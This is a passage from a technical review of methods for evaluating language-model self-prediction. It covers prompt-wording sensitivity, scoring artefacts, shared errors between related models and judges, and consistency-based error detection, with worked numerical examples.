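The property questions of Binder and colleagues prevent a model from being marked correct when it ignores the framing, because it would answer "yes" to a question that asks for the second letter. Other questions in the study ask whether the model would have chosen either B or D in a multiple-choice test, and whether it would have picked the more wealth-seeking of two business decisions. A property question can still be too easy to show self-knowledge, since any competent model can work out that the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6. It can also be hard for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge, since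 a model that processes "yes" as a single token may know its answer but misspell it. Questions about even numbers or sets of options avoid the spelling problem.

Some readers of the paper objected that a property question only rewords the original question. They argued that the model treats "What would the second letter of your answer be?" as "What is the second letter of the answer?", then works out the diagnosis and finds the letter. Models can already take such intermediate steps without writing them out, for example when they name the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton". On this view, a model predicts itself better than another model does only because it answers the same question twice.

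The researchers replied that the property requires an extra computation, and that models do badly on these questions before fine-tuning, which would be odd if the questions were mere rewordings. The paper's results support the second point, since before fine-tuning, models did about as well as a rule that always predicts the most common answer. The sceptics responded that fine-tuning may be what teaches a model to drop the hypothetical framing.

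Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may compute its answer internally and then derive the property from it, which they call self-simulation. The sceptics describe nearly the same process, and the remaining dispute is largely about whether to call it "introspection". The distinction matters little to an evaluator when answers are one word long, since the prediction is right either way. One partial check is to remove "you" from the question and see whether accuracy falls.

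The prompt format may also affect the comparison with an outside predictor. The researchers trained the outside model on the same "suppose you were asked" prompts, so it learned another model's answers while the prompts addressed it as "you". Identical wording avoids favouring either predictor through differences in format, but the "you" is accurate only for the model predicting itself, which might hinder the outside model. Training both to predict "model X" would show whether it does.

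### Rewording the reference model's question

The previous examples kept the reference model's behaviour fixed. Mayne and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the reference model's prompt by giving Qwen3-32B three roles on the heart disease, income and breast cancer questions. For heart disease, the roles were "medical diagnosis assistant", physician and cardiologist.

| Role in the prompt | Agreement without explanation | Agreement with explanation | NSG (95% interval) |
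|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.2% | 80.5% | 27.4% (23.7–30.8) |
| Professional | 71.4% | 79.9% | 29.9% (26.4–33.4) |
| Specialist | 71.3% | 78.9% | 26.3% (22.8–29.7) |

The intervals overlap, and Mayne and colleagues conclude that the wording had no significant effect on NSG, but the test couldn't have detected a small effect. The professional and specialist prompts differ by 3.6 points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 8.5 if the estimates are independent. The experiment used a single reference model and didn't vary the answer format or the instructions for the counterfactual questions. Its most useful result may be that the original prompt had the highest agreement with explanations but not the highest NSG, so the choice of score can matter as much as the choice of role.

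The answers can change even when NSG stays stable. The physician prompt could change the diagnosis for many patients without changing the average predictability of the diagnoses. An evaluator has to compare the reference answers patient by patient to find out whether rewording the prompt changes them.

Repeating the same prompt doesn't reveal how much a model's answers depend on the prompt's wording. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models selected genes from the same gene-activity data. Two prompts with nearly the same meaning produced different selections, even though each produced very stable selections when repeated. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so a careful reader might also have chosen different genes for each. But the result means that a noise ceiling estimated from repeated runs applies only to the wording used in those runs.

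Suppose the model answers "yes" about the older patient in 95% of runs with one wording and in 10% with another. With either wording alone, its answer looks highly predictable, with a maximum accuracy of 95% for the first and 90% for the second. If users choose each wording half the time, a predictor that sees the wording can reach 92.5% accuracy. A predictor that doesn't see it can reach at most 52.5%, by always predicting "yes", because the model answers "yes" in 52.5% of runs overall.

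*Brittlebench* (2026) divides the variation in a model's results into three parts, for differences between questions, between wordings and between runs. For a single patient only the last two remain. If $y$ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and $w$ is the wording, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathrm{Var}_w\big(E[y \mid w]\big) + E_w\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid w)\big].$$

In the example, the wording contributes 0.181 and randomness 0.069, so the wording accounts for 72% of the variation. An evaluator who records only one answer per wording can't separate the two parts. *Brittlebench* treats its reported share for wording as an upper bound because that share can include differences between runs.

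*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures variation between random seeds separately from variation between wordings. It asks each question with one wording and 10 seeds, then with 30 wordings at temperature 0. If refusals leave fewer than two valid answers, it marks the variation between seeds as undefined, because recording it as zero would make a model that always refuses look perfectly stable.

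The effect of wording depends on the task. On creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36% of the variation in originality to the prompt and 41% to the choice of model, while variation within a model accounts for 10–34%. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) finds that prompt templates influence a model's logits, the scores it converts into token probabilities, more than the questions themselves do. This does not necessarily change the answers, because a template that raises the logits of "yes" and "no" equally does not affect the choice between them.

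### Rewording the predictor's instructions

The text classifiers in the study by Poché and colleagues did not receive the predictor's prompt, so any change in agreement after a rewording came from the predictor. The researchers revised an older prompt by placing related information next to each example, describing importance scores in words, and asking for one prediction at a time. They tested 10 prompt types with different examples and explanations, and agreement rose significantly for 8 of them. Scores under the old and new formats had a correlation of 0.87, so prompt types that did well before mostly still did well. Comparing scores within one format is therefore safer than comparing raw scores between studies.

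Predictors also tended to score lower when the prompt told them to simulate the classifier, possibly because they were poor at predicting its errors. If their own answers already matched the classifier's more often than not, changing those answers without good evidence would lose more matches than it gained.

### Letting a model stay neutral

The answer options in a prompt can affect measured agreement more than its wording. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 24 models endorsed in the abstract with the choices they made in dilemmas. Each model first compared pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, which gave a stated ranking of 16 values. Its choices in 3,000 dilemmas gave a second ranking. The score was the rank correlation between the two.

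When the models had to pick a side in both the abstract comparisons and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. It rose to about 0.7 when the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons. The dilemmas still required a choice, so only the model's reported preferences had changed. Mahajan and colleagues explain that the neutral options filter out weak preferences, which a forced choice would turn into arbitrary rankings.

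When the models could be neutral in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. The method discards neutral answers, and some models were neutral almost every time, so their rankings were based on only a few choices. Even with complete data, two unrelated rankings of 16 values typically have a correlation about 0.26 away from zero, so a correlation of 0.2 for a single model is weak evidence that its rankings are related.

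The answer options also affected whether more capable models appeared to have better-matching rankings. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, capability correlated with better matching at 0.58 when only the abstract comparisons allowed neutrality. The correlation was −0.2 with forced choices in both parts and −0.04 with neutral options in both, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Only one of these three formats therefore supports the claim that more capable models know their own values better. An alternative is to treat "depends" as a separate answer, as with refusals, and ask the predictor to predict when the model will give it.

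### Reports and behaviour in the same conversation

If a model reports on itself and performs a task in the same conversation, the report can influence the behaviour it is supposed to predict. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on four tasks. They gave the questionnaire and the task either in the same conversation or in separate ones. They ran each model under 54 conditions with different temperatures, seeds and system prompts, and checked whether its behaviour varied with its reports. The last two columns show how well the reports and behaviour in one arrangement matched those in the other.

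| Task | Report vs behaviour, same conversation | Report vs behaviour, separate conversations | Consistency of reports | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.81 | +0.45 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | +0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.23 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.52 | +0.98 |

For sycophancy, the link between the models' reports and their behaviour disappeared when the models could no longer see the questionnaire. Their reports stayed fairly similar, but their behaviour changed. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire had primed the behaviour, because a model asked to evaluate a policy tends to adopt it. Randomness alone would also push the consistency of behaviour towards zero, but it can't explain strongly negative values such as Qwen 235B's −0.96, which means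 that its behaviour almost exactly reversed between the two arrangements.

The honesty result mostly held in separate conversations, which makes it better evidence that reports and behaviour have a common source in the model. The implicit bias result also mostly held, with models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes producing more of them. A predictor that accounted for this negative correlation could use the reports just as well as if it were positive. When the tasks were pooled, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations.

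The questions also have to ask about the specific behaviour being predicted. The figures above come from items about a particular act, such as an intention to turn over cards carefully in this game. Items from the Big Five, a standard test of broad personality traits, predicted almost nothing even in the same conversation, with correlations of at most 0.07 on honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking. But writing items for language models isn't enough. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used 300 items on behaviours such as over-refusal and hedging, and only the reports about verbosity matched behaviour.

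Showing a model its own report doesn't reliably make it act accordingly, either. When Mahajan and colleagues added each model's stated ranking of values to its system prompt, the match with its choices rarely improved and often got worse. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect of a visible report for each task. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend separate conversations for predictions about deployment, where a model usually won't have filled in a questionnaire first.

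### Asking for a judgement or reading the probabilities

An evaluator can ask a model which of two sentences is better, or compare the probabilities the model gives them. Song and colleagues compared these two methods to test for privileged access. Pasternak examined how well each method works on emphasis. After the question "Who did Phil give a book to?", the reply "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is natural and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Pasternak tested 17 models, with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters, on 282 such pairs, using eight ways of marking emphasis.

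Sentence probabilities favoured the right sentence more often than chance in every model. Small models did worse when asked directly. Questions that showed both sentences generally worked better than yes/no questions about one sentence at a time. But three of the larger Gemma 4 models did far better when asked to choose between the sentences than when scored by sentence probabilities. Two of the three had this large advantage with only one of the two wordings of the question.

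Pasternak suggests that models rarely use emphasis unprompted, so both sentences are improbable and the comparison between them becomes noisy. To test this, he replaced capitals and bold type with random symbols that a model would be even less likely to write. Accuracy fell with both methods, but by a larger proportion with sentence probabilities, as his explanation predicts.

In self-prediction, a mismatch between a model's judgement and its sentence probabilities can therefore mean either that the model lacks knowledge of its own tendencies or that the probabilities are a poor measure of what it knows about the sentences. Pasternak compares the two methods to producing and understanding language, and argues that neither has to be the true measure. The probabilities are the more direct record for predicting what a model will write, but its answers are more direct if users will ask it for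 judgements.

### Sensitivity that comes from the scoring

Some apparent effects of wording come from how the answers are scored. Suppose a model is asked in two different wordings whether a patient has heart disease, and it replies "Yes, probably" to one and "Heart disease is likely" to the other. A program that searches for "yes" will record a change of diagnosis that didn't happen and mark a correct prediction wrong.

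In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested how common such errors are with seven models, six sets of questions and 12 prompt templates. When they scored models on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, by the probabilities of the answer options, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model read the full replies and judged whether they were correct, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Using the judge also raised the average correlation between rankings of the four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On maths problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions was about as stable as the judge, so the instability comes from crude scoring rules rather than from rule-based scoring in general.

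Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts is an artefact of scoring. Their conclusion is convincing for average accuracy, but predicting behaviour requires individual answers to stay the same. Two wordings can each produce 80 correct answers out of 100 and still disagree about correctness on up to 40 questions. In the study's human ratings of answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, all 12 templates gave the same result, right or wrong, for only 52% of the 50 questions checked. Two templates would disagree less often than all 12 do, but the ratings don't count cases where a model replaces one wrong answer with another.

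Using a model as the judge adds another prompt whose wording can affect the results. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 judge prompts on six features, including the role they assign and whether they use commands. No feature consistently made different judges agree more. Hua and colleagues gave their judges the easier task of comparing a reply with a known correct answer, and two different judges gave nearly identical results on ARC-Challenge. An evaluator can check a particular judge by grading the same stored replies again with a reworded judge prompt. Because the replies are the same, any changes in the recorded results come from the grading.

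## Related models as reference, predictor and judge

Two models can give matching answers because they share a prompt format or an origin. Developers often build several models on the same trained network, and some train new models on text generated by older ones. If the reference model gets a diagnosis wrong, a related predictor may make the same mistake when it works out the diagnosis itself. Its prediction then matches the reference model's answer, even though it used no information about that model.

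### Why relatives make the same mistakes

Fine-tuning leaves much of a model unchanged, so two models fine-tuned from the same base tend to keep the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when Meta's Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 97% of the time. This is consistent with the vision model being built on a related text-only model.

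Training on another model's outputs can have a similar effect. Suppose a developer uses an older model to label patient descriptions, then trains a new model on the labels. If the older model wrongly treats a normal resting ECG as proof of a healthy heart, the new model learns this mistake along with the correct diagnoses. Unrelated models can still pick up the same misconception from the same web pages, and a badly worded question can mislead all of them.

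Sharing errors with the reference model can raise a predictor's score a lot. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each, and the reference model and two predictors each get 800 right. The first predictor is unrelated to the reference model, and its errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. It and the reference model are both right on 640 questions and both wrong on 40, and they pick the same wrong option on about 13 of those 40, so they agree on 65% of the test. The second predictor is related to the reference model. It gets 150 of the reference model's 200 missed questions wrong too, and picks the same wrong option on 135 of them. Together with the 750 questions both get right, that makes them agree on 88.5% of the test.

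Both predictors answered the questions themselves, and they are equally good at the task. Including more of the reference model's mistakes exposes a predictor that relies only on skill, but it also widens the lead of the predictor related to the reference model. If half of the items are mistakes, the unrelated predictor scores 43% and the related one 81%.

A related model may be a good choice for someone who only wants accurate forecasts. But its score isn't evidence that an explanation was useful or that a model has self-knowledge, and its accuracy may not last. If the developer fine-tunes the reference model to correct the ECG mistake, the related model will still make it and will mispredict the reference model's answers for the patients affected by that mistake.

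### Measuring similarity beyond shared skill

Raw agreement makes capable models look related even when they aren't. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two independent models that are each 90% accurate. They agree on at least 81% of the questions, because both are right that often (0.9 × 0.9). If each model were 50% accurate, the minimum would be 25%.

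An older measure called *error consistency* subtracts the agreement expected from the two accuracies, but it treats any two wrong answers as a match. Two models that are always wrong in different ways would get a perfect score. Goel and colleagues therefore propose *Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement* (CAPA), which requires the wrong answers to be the same:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o \mid x)\,p_2(o \mid x),$$

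$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{n_x - 1}.$$

Here $D$ is the set of questions, $p_1(o \mid x)$ is the probability the first model gives to option $o$ on question $x$, $n_x$ is the number of options, and $\bar p_1$ is the average probability the first model gives to the correct option. The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the models would match if each sampled an answer. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the chance that both are right plus the chance that both happen to pick the same wrong option. The formula has the form of Cohen's kappa, but derives chance agreement from accuracy instead of from how often each model gives each answer.

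For two models that are 90% accurate on questions with four options, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 81.3%. If they agree on 90% of the questions, CAPA is 0.46. A CAPA of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would.

Because CAPA compares sampled answers, a model can score low even against an exact copy of itself. If a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 70% on every yes/no question, and that answer is right 80% of the time, its CAPA with its copy is only 0.11. Goel and colleagues also describe a version for when the probabilities are unavailable, which gives the chosen answer a probability of 1. The copy scores 1 on that version, so this version is better when the evaluator has recorded the reference answers at temperature 0.

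### Which models share errors

Kim and colleagues analysed answers from two public leaderboards to find out what leads models to make the same mistakes. One leaderboard had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other, Stanford's HELM, had 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers were the same. The average was 42% on the first leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong options would give about 13%, and 60% on HELM, where it would give 33%.

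They then used a regression to estimate how this share varies with features of the pair. The last row of the table is the sum of three of the regression's coefficients.

| Feature of the pair | 349 models | HELM, 71 models |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Gap in size larger by one standard deviation | −2.2 points | no data |
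| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

On HELM, accuracy mattered far more than a shared developer. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that models' errors converge as the models improve, and Goel and colleagues report the same trend using CAPA. But a highly accurate model mostly fails on questions that are difficult, misleading or faulty, and these may have one especially tempting wrong option. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct than others, and that better models may prefer them. Part of the trend could therefore come from the questions these models still get wrong.

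The developer's name isn't a reliable guide to whether two models are related. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Some of the apparent similarity between models also comes from answer format. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Beyond overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. After corrections for letter preference and guessing, the little that remained was barely significant, and Ali traced it to the same small model and two pairs of near-duplicates. Whether two models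 choose the same wrong option is a different question, so these results don't refute Kim and colleagues, but they are a good reason to rotate the options before concluding that two models share a misconception.

A tempting wrong option is a problem for both CAPA and the leaderboard analysis, because unrelated models will fall for it too. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for this by using other models as the standard of comparison. They had 38 models answer the questions of ten benchmarks five times each, which gives up to 25 pairings of answers per question for each of the 703 pairs of models. Their measure, *correlated wrong-answer agreement* (CWA), starts from the pairings in which at least one model is wrong and counts the share in which both give the same wrong answer. If $W$ is this share,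 and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the two models' error rates, the share $E$ expected by chance and the corrected score $S$ are

$$E = h \cdot \frac{e_1 e_2}{1 - (1-e_1)(1-e_2)}, \qquad S = \frac{W - E}{1 - E}.$$

The fraction in $E$ is the probability that both models are wrong, given that at least one is. The factor $h$ is how often two wrong answers from the other 36 models match. If most models choose the same wrong option, $h$ is high, and a match on that option adds little to the pair's score. Unlike CAPA, the measure ignores questions that both models get right.

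The table shows the measures for the two predictors from the 1,000-question example, assuming that wrong answers from other models match a third of the time.

| Measure | Unrelated predictor | Relative |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on all questions | 65% | 88.5% |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 33% | 90% |
| CAPA | 0 | 0.67 |
| Chance-corrected shared wrong answers | 0 | 0.52 |

A corrected score near 0 doesn't guarantee that a predictor is independent of the reference model. If all models learned the ECG mistake, they would all agree on it, and the correction would treat that agreement as normal. An evaluator who wants to know how much shared errors have raised a prediction score therefore also needs the uncorrected figure.

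Tieman and Markou also tested whether models' ordinary writing could be used to predict which models share errors. They collected 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and compressed replies from two models as one file. The file is smaller when the replies share more patterns. After a correction for character frequency, pairs whose writing differed more shared fewer errors. The rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), controlling for the models' accuracy and how similar their replies were in meaning. The average corrected score for shared errors was 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 among those with the least similar. Comparing writing in this way could help an evaluator choose between candidate predictors, but the link is weak, and even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would produce.

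### Family favouritism among predictors

Several predictors in the study by Mayne and colleagues came from the same model families as the reference models. Gemma 3 27B, for example, predicted the answers of four Gemma models, including itself. If such a predictor shares the reference model's errors, it should score higher both with and without explanations, so the NSG removes part of its advantage. If explanations raise agreement from 80% to 86% for a predictor from the same family and from 70% to 79% for an unrelated one, the NSG is 30% for both. A bias remains only if explanations from a predictor's own family help it more than other explanations do, for instance because their phrasing is familiar.

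Mayne and colleagues used a chart of each predictor's results to check whether predictors favoured explanations from their own model family. Gemma 3 27B appeared to favour explanations from Gemma models. The two OpenAI predictors showed no bias towards the GPT-5 models, and Gemini 3 Flash gave its own family relatively low scores. Mayne and colleagues don't comment on Qwen3-32B. They consider any bias marginal, and argue that averaging over five predictors reduces it further.

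They judged this by eye, without a statistical test. A simple test would compare the gap between model families across predictors. For example, a Gemma predictor might have an NSG of 40% for Gemma models and 34% for GPT-5 models, while an OpenAI predictor has 36% and 33%. Gemma's explanations are better for both predictors, by 6 and 3 points. The 3-point difference between these gaps could arise because the Gemma predictor, the OpenAI predictor, or both gain more from explanations by models in their own family. A predictor from a third family would help to separate these possibilities.

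Mayne and colleagues measured how similarly the predictors rank the 18 reference models. They used Kendall's W, which is 1 if all rankings are identical and close to 0 if many rankings have nothing in common. W was 0.75 across the five predictors, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.69 between two predictors. It was 0.861 between ensembles of two predictors, 0.906 between ensembles of three and 0.95 between ensembles of four.

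The W of 0.95 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any two ensembles of four share three members. Even if the five predictors' scores were completely unrelated, the ensembles would have a W of about 0.8. The result does show that leaving out any one predictor hardly changes the ranking, which limits how much one biased predictor can distort it, but it can't rule out a bias that all five share.

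### From self-preference to affinity

Shared errors also distort grading. If a judge has no answer key and marks an answer correct whenever it matches the judge's own, each model's score is its rate of agreement with the judge. With the reference model from the 1,000-question example as judge, the related predictor would score 88.5% and the unrelated predictor 65%, although both are right 80% of the time. A model with perfect answers would score 80%, less than the related predictor.

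Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers as the answer key on the leaderboards inflated the scores of models less accurate than that model, especially those from the same developer, and lowered the scores of more accurate ones.

Concern about biased judges initially focused on *self-preference*. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models used as judges favour their own text. Goel and colleagues tested whether using a different model as judge is enough to prevent bias. They gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions in both multiple-choice and free-text form. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure accuracy and similarity, and had nine judge models mark the free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key.

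The scores a judge gave correlated with the models' similarity to it at 0.84 on average. Some of this correlation is legitimate, since accurate models deserve high scores and also tend to resemble a capable judge. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for all nine judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%. Accuracy may differ between the two formats, so the control may not have removed all of its influence. But nine judges from four families showed the same pattern, so the difference in format is unlikely to explain all of the remaining correlation.

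When a prediction test uses a model as a grader to determine what the reference answer was, and the grader resembles the reference model, it may interpret an ambiguous reply the way the reference model would, or miss an error that it would make itself.

### One error in a single-model pipeline

An evaluator who is short of time might have one model write the questions, supply the reference answers, predict those answers, and grade how well the predictions match. That model might wrongly treat a normal resting ECG as ruling out heart disease, even though many people with narrowed heart arteries have a normal ECG at rest.

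The model writes a test question about a 65-year-old man who has chest pain when he climbs stairs and a normal resting ECG, and it lists "no heart disease" as the correct answer. In a new conversation, it answers the question with "no", which becomes the reference answer. In a third conversation, it predicts that the model would answer "no", and in a fourth it grades the prediction as a match. The evaluator records both the diagnosis and the prediction as correct. Repeating the procedure gives the same result.

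The prediction was correct, because the model did answer "no". But the diagnosis counts as correct only because the model checked its answer against its own key. The match is weak evidence of self-knowledge, since the same mistaken rule produces "no" at every step without the model reflecting on how it behaves.

The error can also make the record of behaviour inaccurate. Suppose the model's reply is longer and ends, "The normal ECG is reassuring, but he should see a cardiologist this week." A doctor grading this reply might record it as "unsure". The model may record it as "no", because it also gives the ECG too much weight when grading. A predictor that correctly expected an uncertain reply would then be marked wrong.

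The model also writes the questions, which introduces a further bias. It may write mostly cases that its rule decides clearly, and few in which the ECG conflicts with other evidence. Agreement on these questions will then be higher than on real patients.

Replacing the grader would not expose the mistake, because a different grader would still find that both answers were "no". Replacing the predictor with an unrelated model that works out the diagnosis itself might help, since that model might answer "yes". The evaluator would then see a disagreement but not know which model was right about the patient. Only a diagnosis from outside the pipeline, such as the result of an angiogram, would show which was right.

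### Agreement between writing and checking

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) measured *generator-evaluator self-consistency*, or how well a model agrees with itself when it writes something and then checks it. In one test, a model changes a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then solves the changed question. In others, it gives examples of a concept or reasons for an answer, and later judges whether they meet the original requirement. The study covered ten models and 491 concepts, with 3,951 individual tests.

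Agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.89 when models checked a single example of a concept, but 0.60 when they checked a list of examples. In one case, Gemini 2.5 described the six-yard line on a football pitch and listed its attributes, then judged that the example lacked some of them.

Mancoridis and Hitzig then asked whether consistent models are safer to use. They compared consistency with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The analysis covered 440 pairs of a model and a medical concept and controlled for the model's accuracy on exam questions about that concept. More consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. The coefficient was 1.116 on a logit scale, so a consistency score 0.1 higher was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

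When Mancoridis and Hitzig compared concepts within the same model, the coefficient fell to 0.147 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The pattern therefore rests largely on differences between ten models, and it was only moderately significant (p = 0.036) after they allowed for this. It also weakened considerably when they left out one test, about correct answers with incomplete reasons.

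Another possible explanation is that some models tend to say "yes" when asked to check anything. They would appear consistent because they approve their own work, and the same lack of criticism might lead them to repeat medical mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate this habit from real consistency. The study gives good reason not to use self-consistency as a basis for choosing a model for medical work, but it doesn't show that making a model more consistent would make it less safe.

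### Errors that survive rewording

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, looked at individual answers instead of averages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 200 finance questions from each of four sets. Despite the paper's title, they didn't grade anything. Other models altered the questions in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options, paraphrasing the text or translating it, and produced three variants of each kind. This gave 23,170 cases, each made up of an original question and its variants.

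The consistency score for a case is $1 - H/\log n$, where $n$ is the number of answers and $H$ is their entropy, a measure of how spread out they are. The score is 1 if all the answers are the same and 0 if they are all different. The error rates in the table are calculated from the counts.

| Consistency | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
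| All cases | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Inconsistent answers were almost six times as likely to be wrong as consistent ones, so inconsistency is a useful warning sign. An evaluator who kept only the consistent answers would reduce the error rate by a third. But 60% of the errors would remain, and in 77.7% of those the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant.

Zhang and colleagues also stress that the number of consistent errors barely changes when they raise the threshold. For multiple-choice questions, this follows largely from their formula. With one original question and three variants, one different answer lowers the score to 0.59, so any threshold between 0.6 and 1 selects only unanimous answers. Their curve flattens at about 0.6. The 60% result is sound, but its stability above a threshold of 0.6 isn't additional evidence.

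The two models often failed on the same questions. Both were wrong on 282 of the 4,264 cases they shared, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent. That estimate assumes that all questions are equally difficult. Hard questions make two models fail together even if they share no misconception, so the comparison overstates how related their errors are. The shared failures still limit how well one model can catch the other's mistakes.

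Other comparisons provide smaller amounts of evidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answers to difficult science questions, both with high confidence. The sample had only 46 questions, and at least one comparison wasn't statistically significant. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) compared answers to the same question in two languages. Of 11,401 pairs with matching answers, 225 (about 2%) were wrong, and a check that looks only for different answers would miss all of them.

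### When consistency is informative

Consistency is useful for finding errors that vary from run to run, such as slips in a long calculation. If a model answers a yes/no question wrongly in 30% of runs, the majority answer from 11 runs will be wrong only about 8% of the time. But if the model is wrong in 70% of runs, the majority will be wrong about 92% of the time. More runs bring these figures closer to 0% and 100%. Repetition therefore shows which answer the model gives most often, and improves accuracy only when that answer is right.

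The number of possible answers also matters. If two independent calculations both give 4,817, they are unlikely to have made the same random error, because they could have reached thousands of other numbers. With only two options, any two wrong answers must match, so agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

A self-consistent error is hard to detect because it looks like firm knowledge. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues in which detectors based on consistency did worse than chance on such errors. This is plausible because a model may repeat a misconception every time but vary its answers to difficult questions that it usually gets right. A detector that treats consistency as a sign of correctness will then rank the misconception above many correct answers.

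A model that always says "no heart disease" will probably say it again, so its errors don't make its behaviour harder to predict. But its consistency is evidence about a patient's health only if separate evidence shows that the model is usually right about similar cases.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest protection against a related model's advantage is to ask the predictor the original question too, without mentioning the reference model. In the 1,000-question example, the related model's own answers match the reference model's 88.5% of the time. If its predictions also match 88.5% of the time, they give no evidence that it has information about the reference model beyond what the two models have in common. This check requires one extra answer per question. It can't show whether the predictor used information about the reference model to reach the same answers, so the most informative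 questions are those where the predictor's own answer differs from the reference answer.

An unrelated predictor avoids part of the problem. The evaluator should choose it by measured similarity, because the Google and Writer models would have seemed unrelated from their names. CAPA can measure similarity using answers that leaderboards have already collected, if they are published question by question, while the compression method of Tieman and Markou required 5,000 replies per model. An unrelated predictor may be weaker or more expensive, and if capable models are converging, there will be few strong candidates whose errors are independent.

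Averaging over several predictors limits the influence of any one of them, but costs several times as much and does little about errors they share. If the errors of any two predictors have a correlation of $r$, then $m$ predictors reduce random error only as much as

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

independent ones would. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with human ones. For typical models from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. At that level, five models are worth about 1.4 independent ones, and no number of them would be worth more than about 1.5. The true correlation is probably lower, because any mistake in a human rating counts as an error for all the models at once.

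To check whether answers are true, an evaluator needs an answer key from outside the models. According to Zhang and colleagues, a 2026 study by Krumdick and colleagues found that judges without a reference answer agreed with human experts mainly on questions the judges could answer themselves. Expert answers are expensive, and Kim and colleagues rated only 450 of their 1,800 résumé pairs by hand. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking a small labelled sample before relying on a consistency filter in a new field. If 400 consistent answers had an error rate of 5.8%, the 95% interval would be about 3.5% to 8.1%, precise enough to tell a usable filter from a dangerous one.

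Answer keys can be wrong too. In one of Ding's examples, the key listed B as correct, but all four models chose D. The models may share a misconception, or the question may be faulty. Their agreement doesn't show which, but it is a good reason to have an expert look at that question first.

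## A model predicting its own answers

The reference model may score well at predicting its own answers only because the same habits produced both the prediction and the answer. Researchers who believe that some models have self-knowledge rely on a comparison with a second model.

### The argument for privileged access

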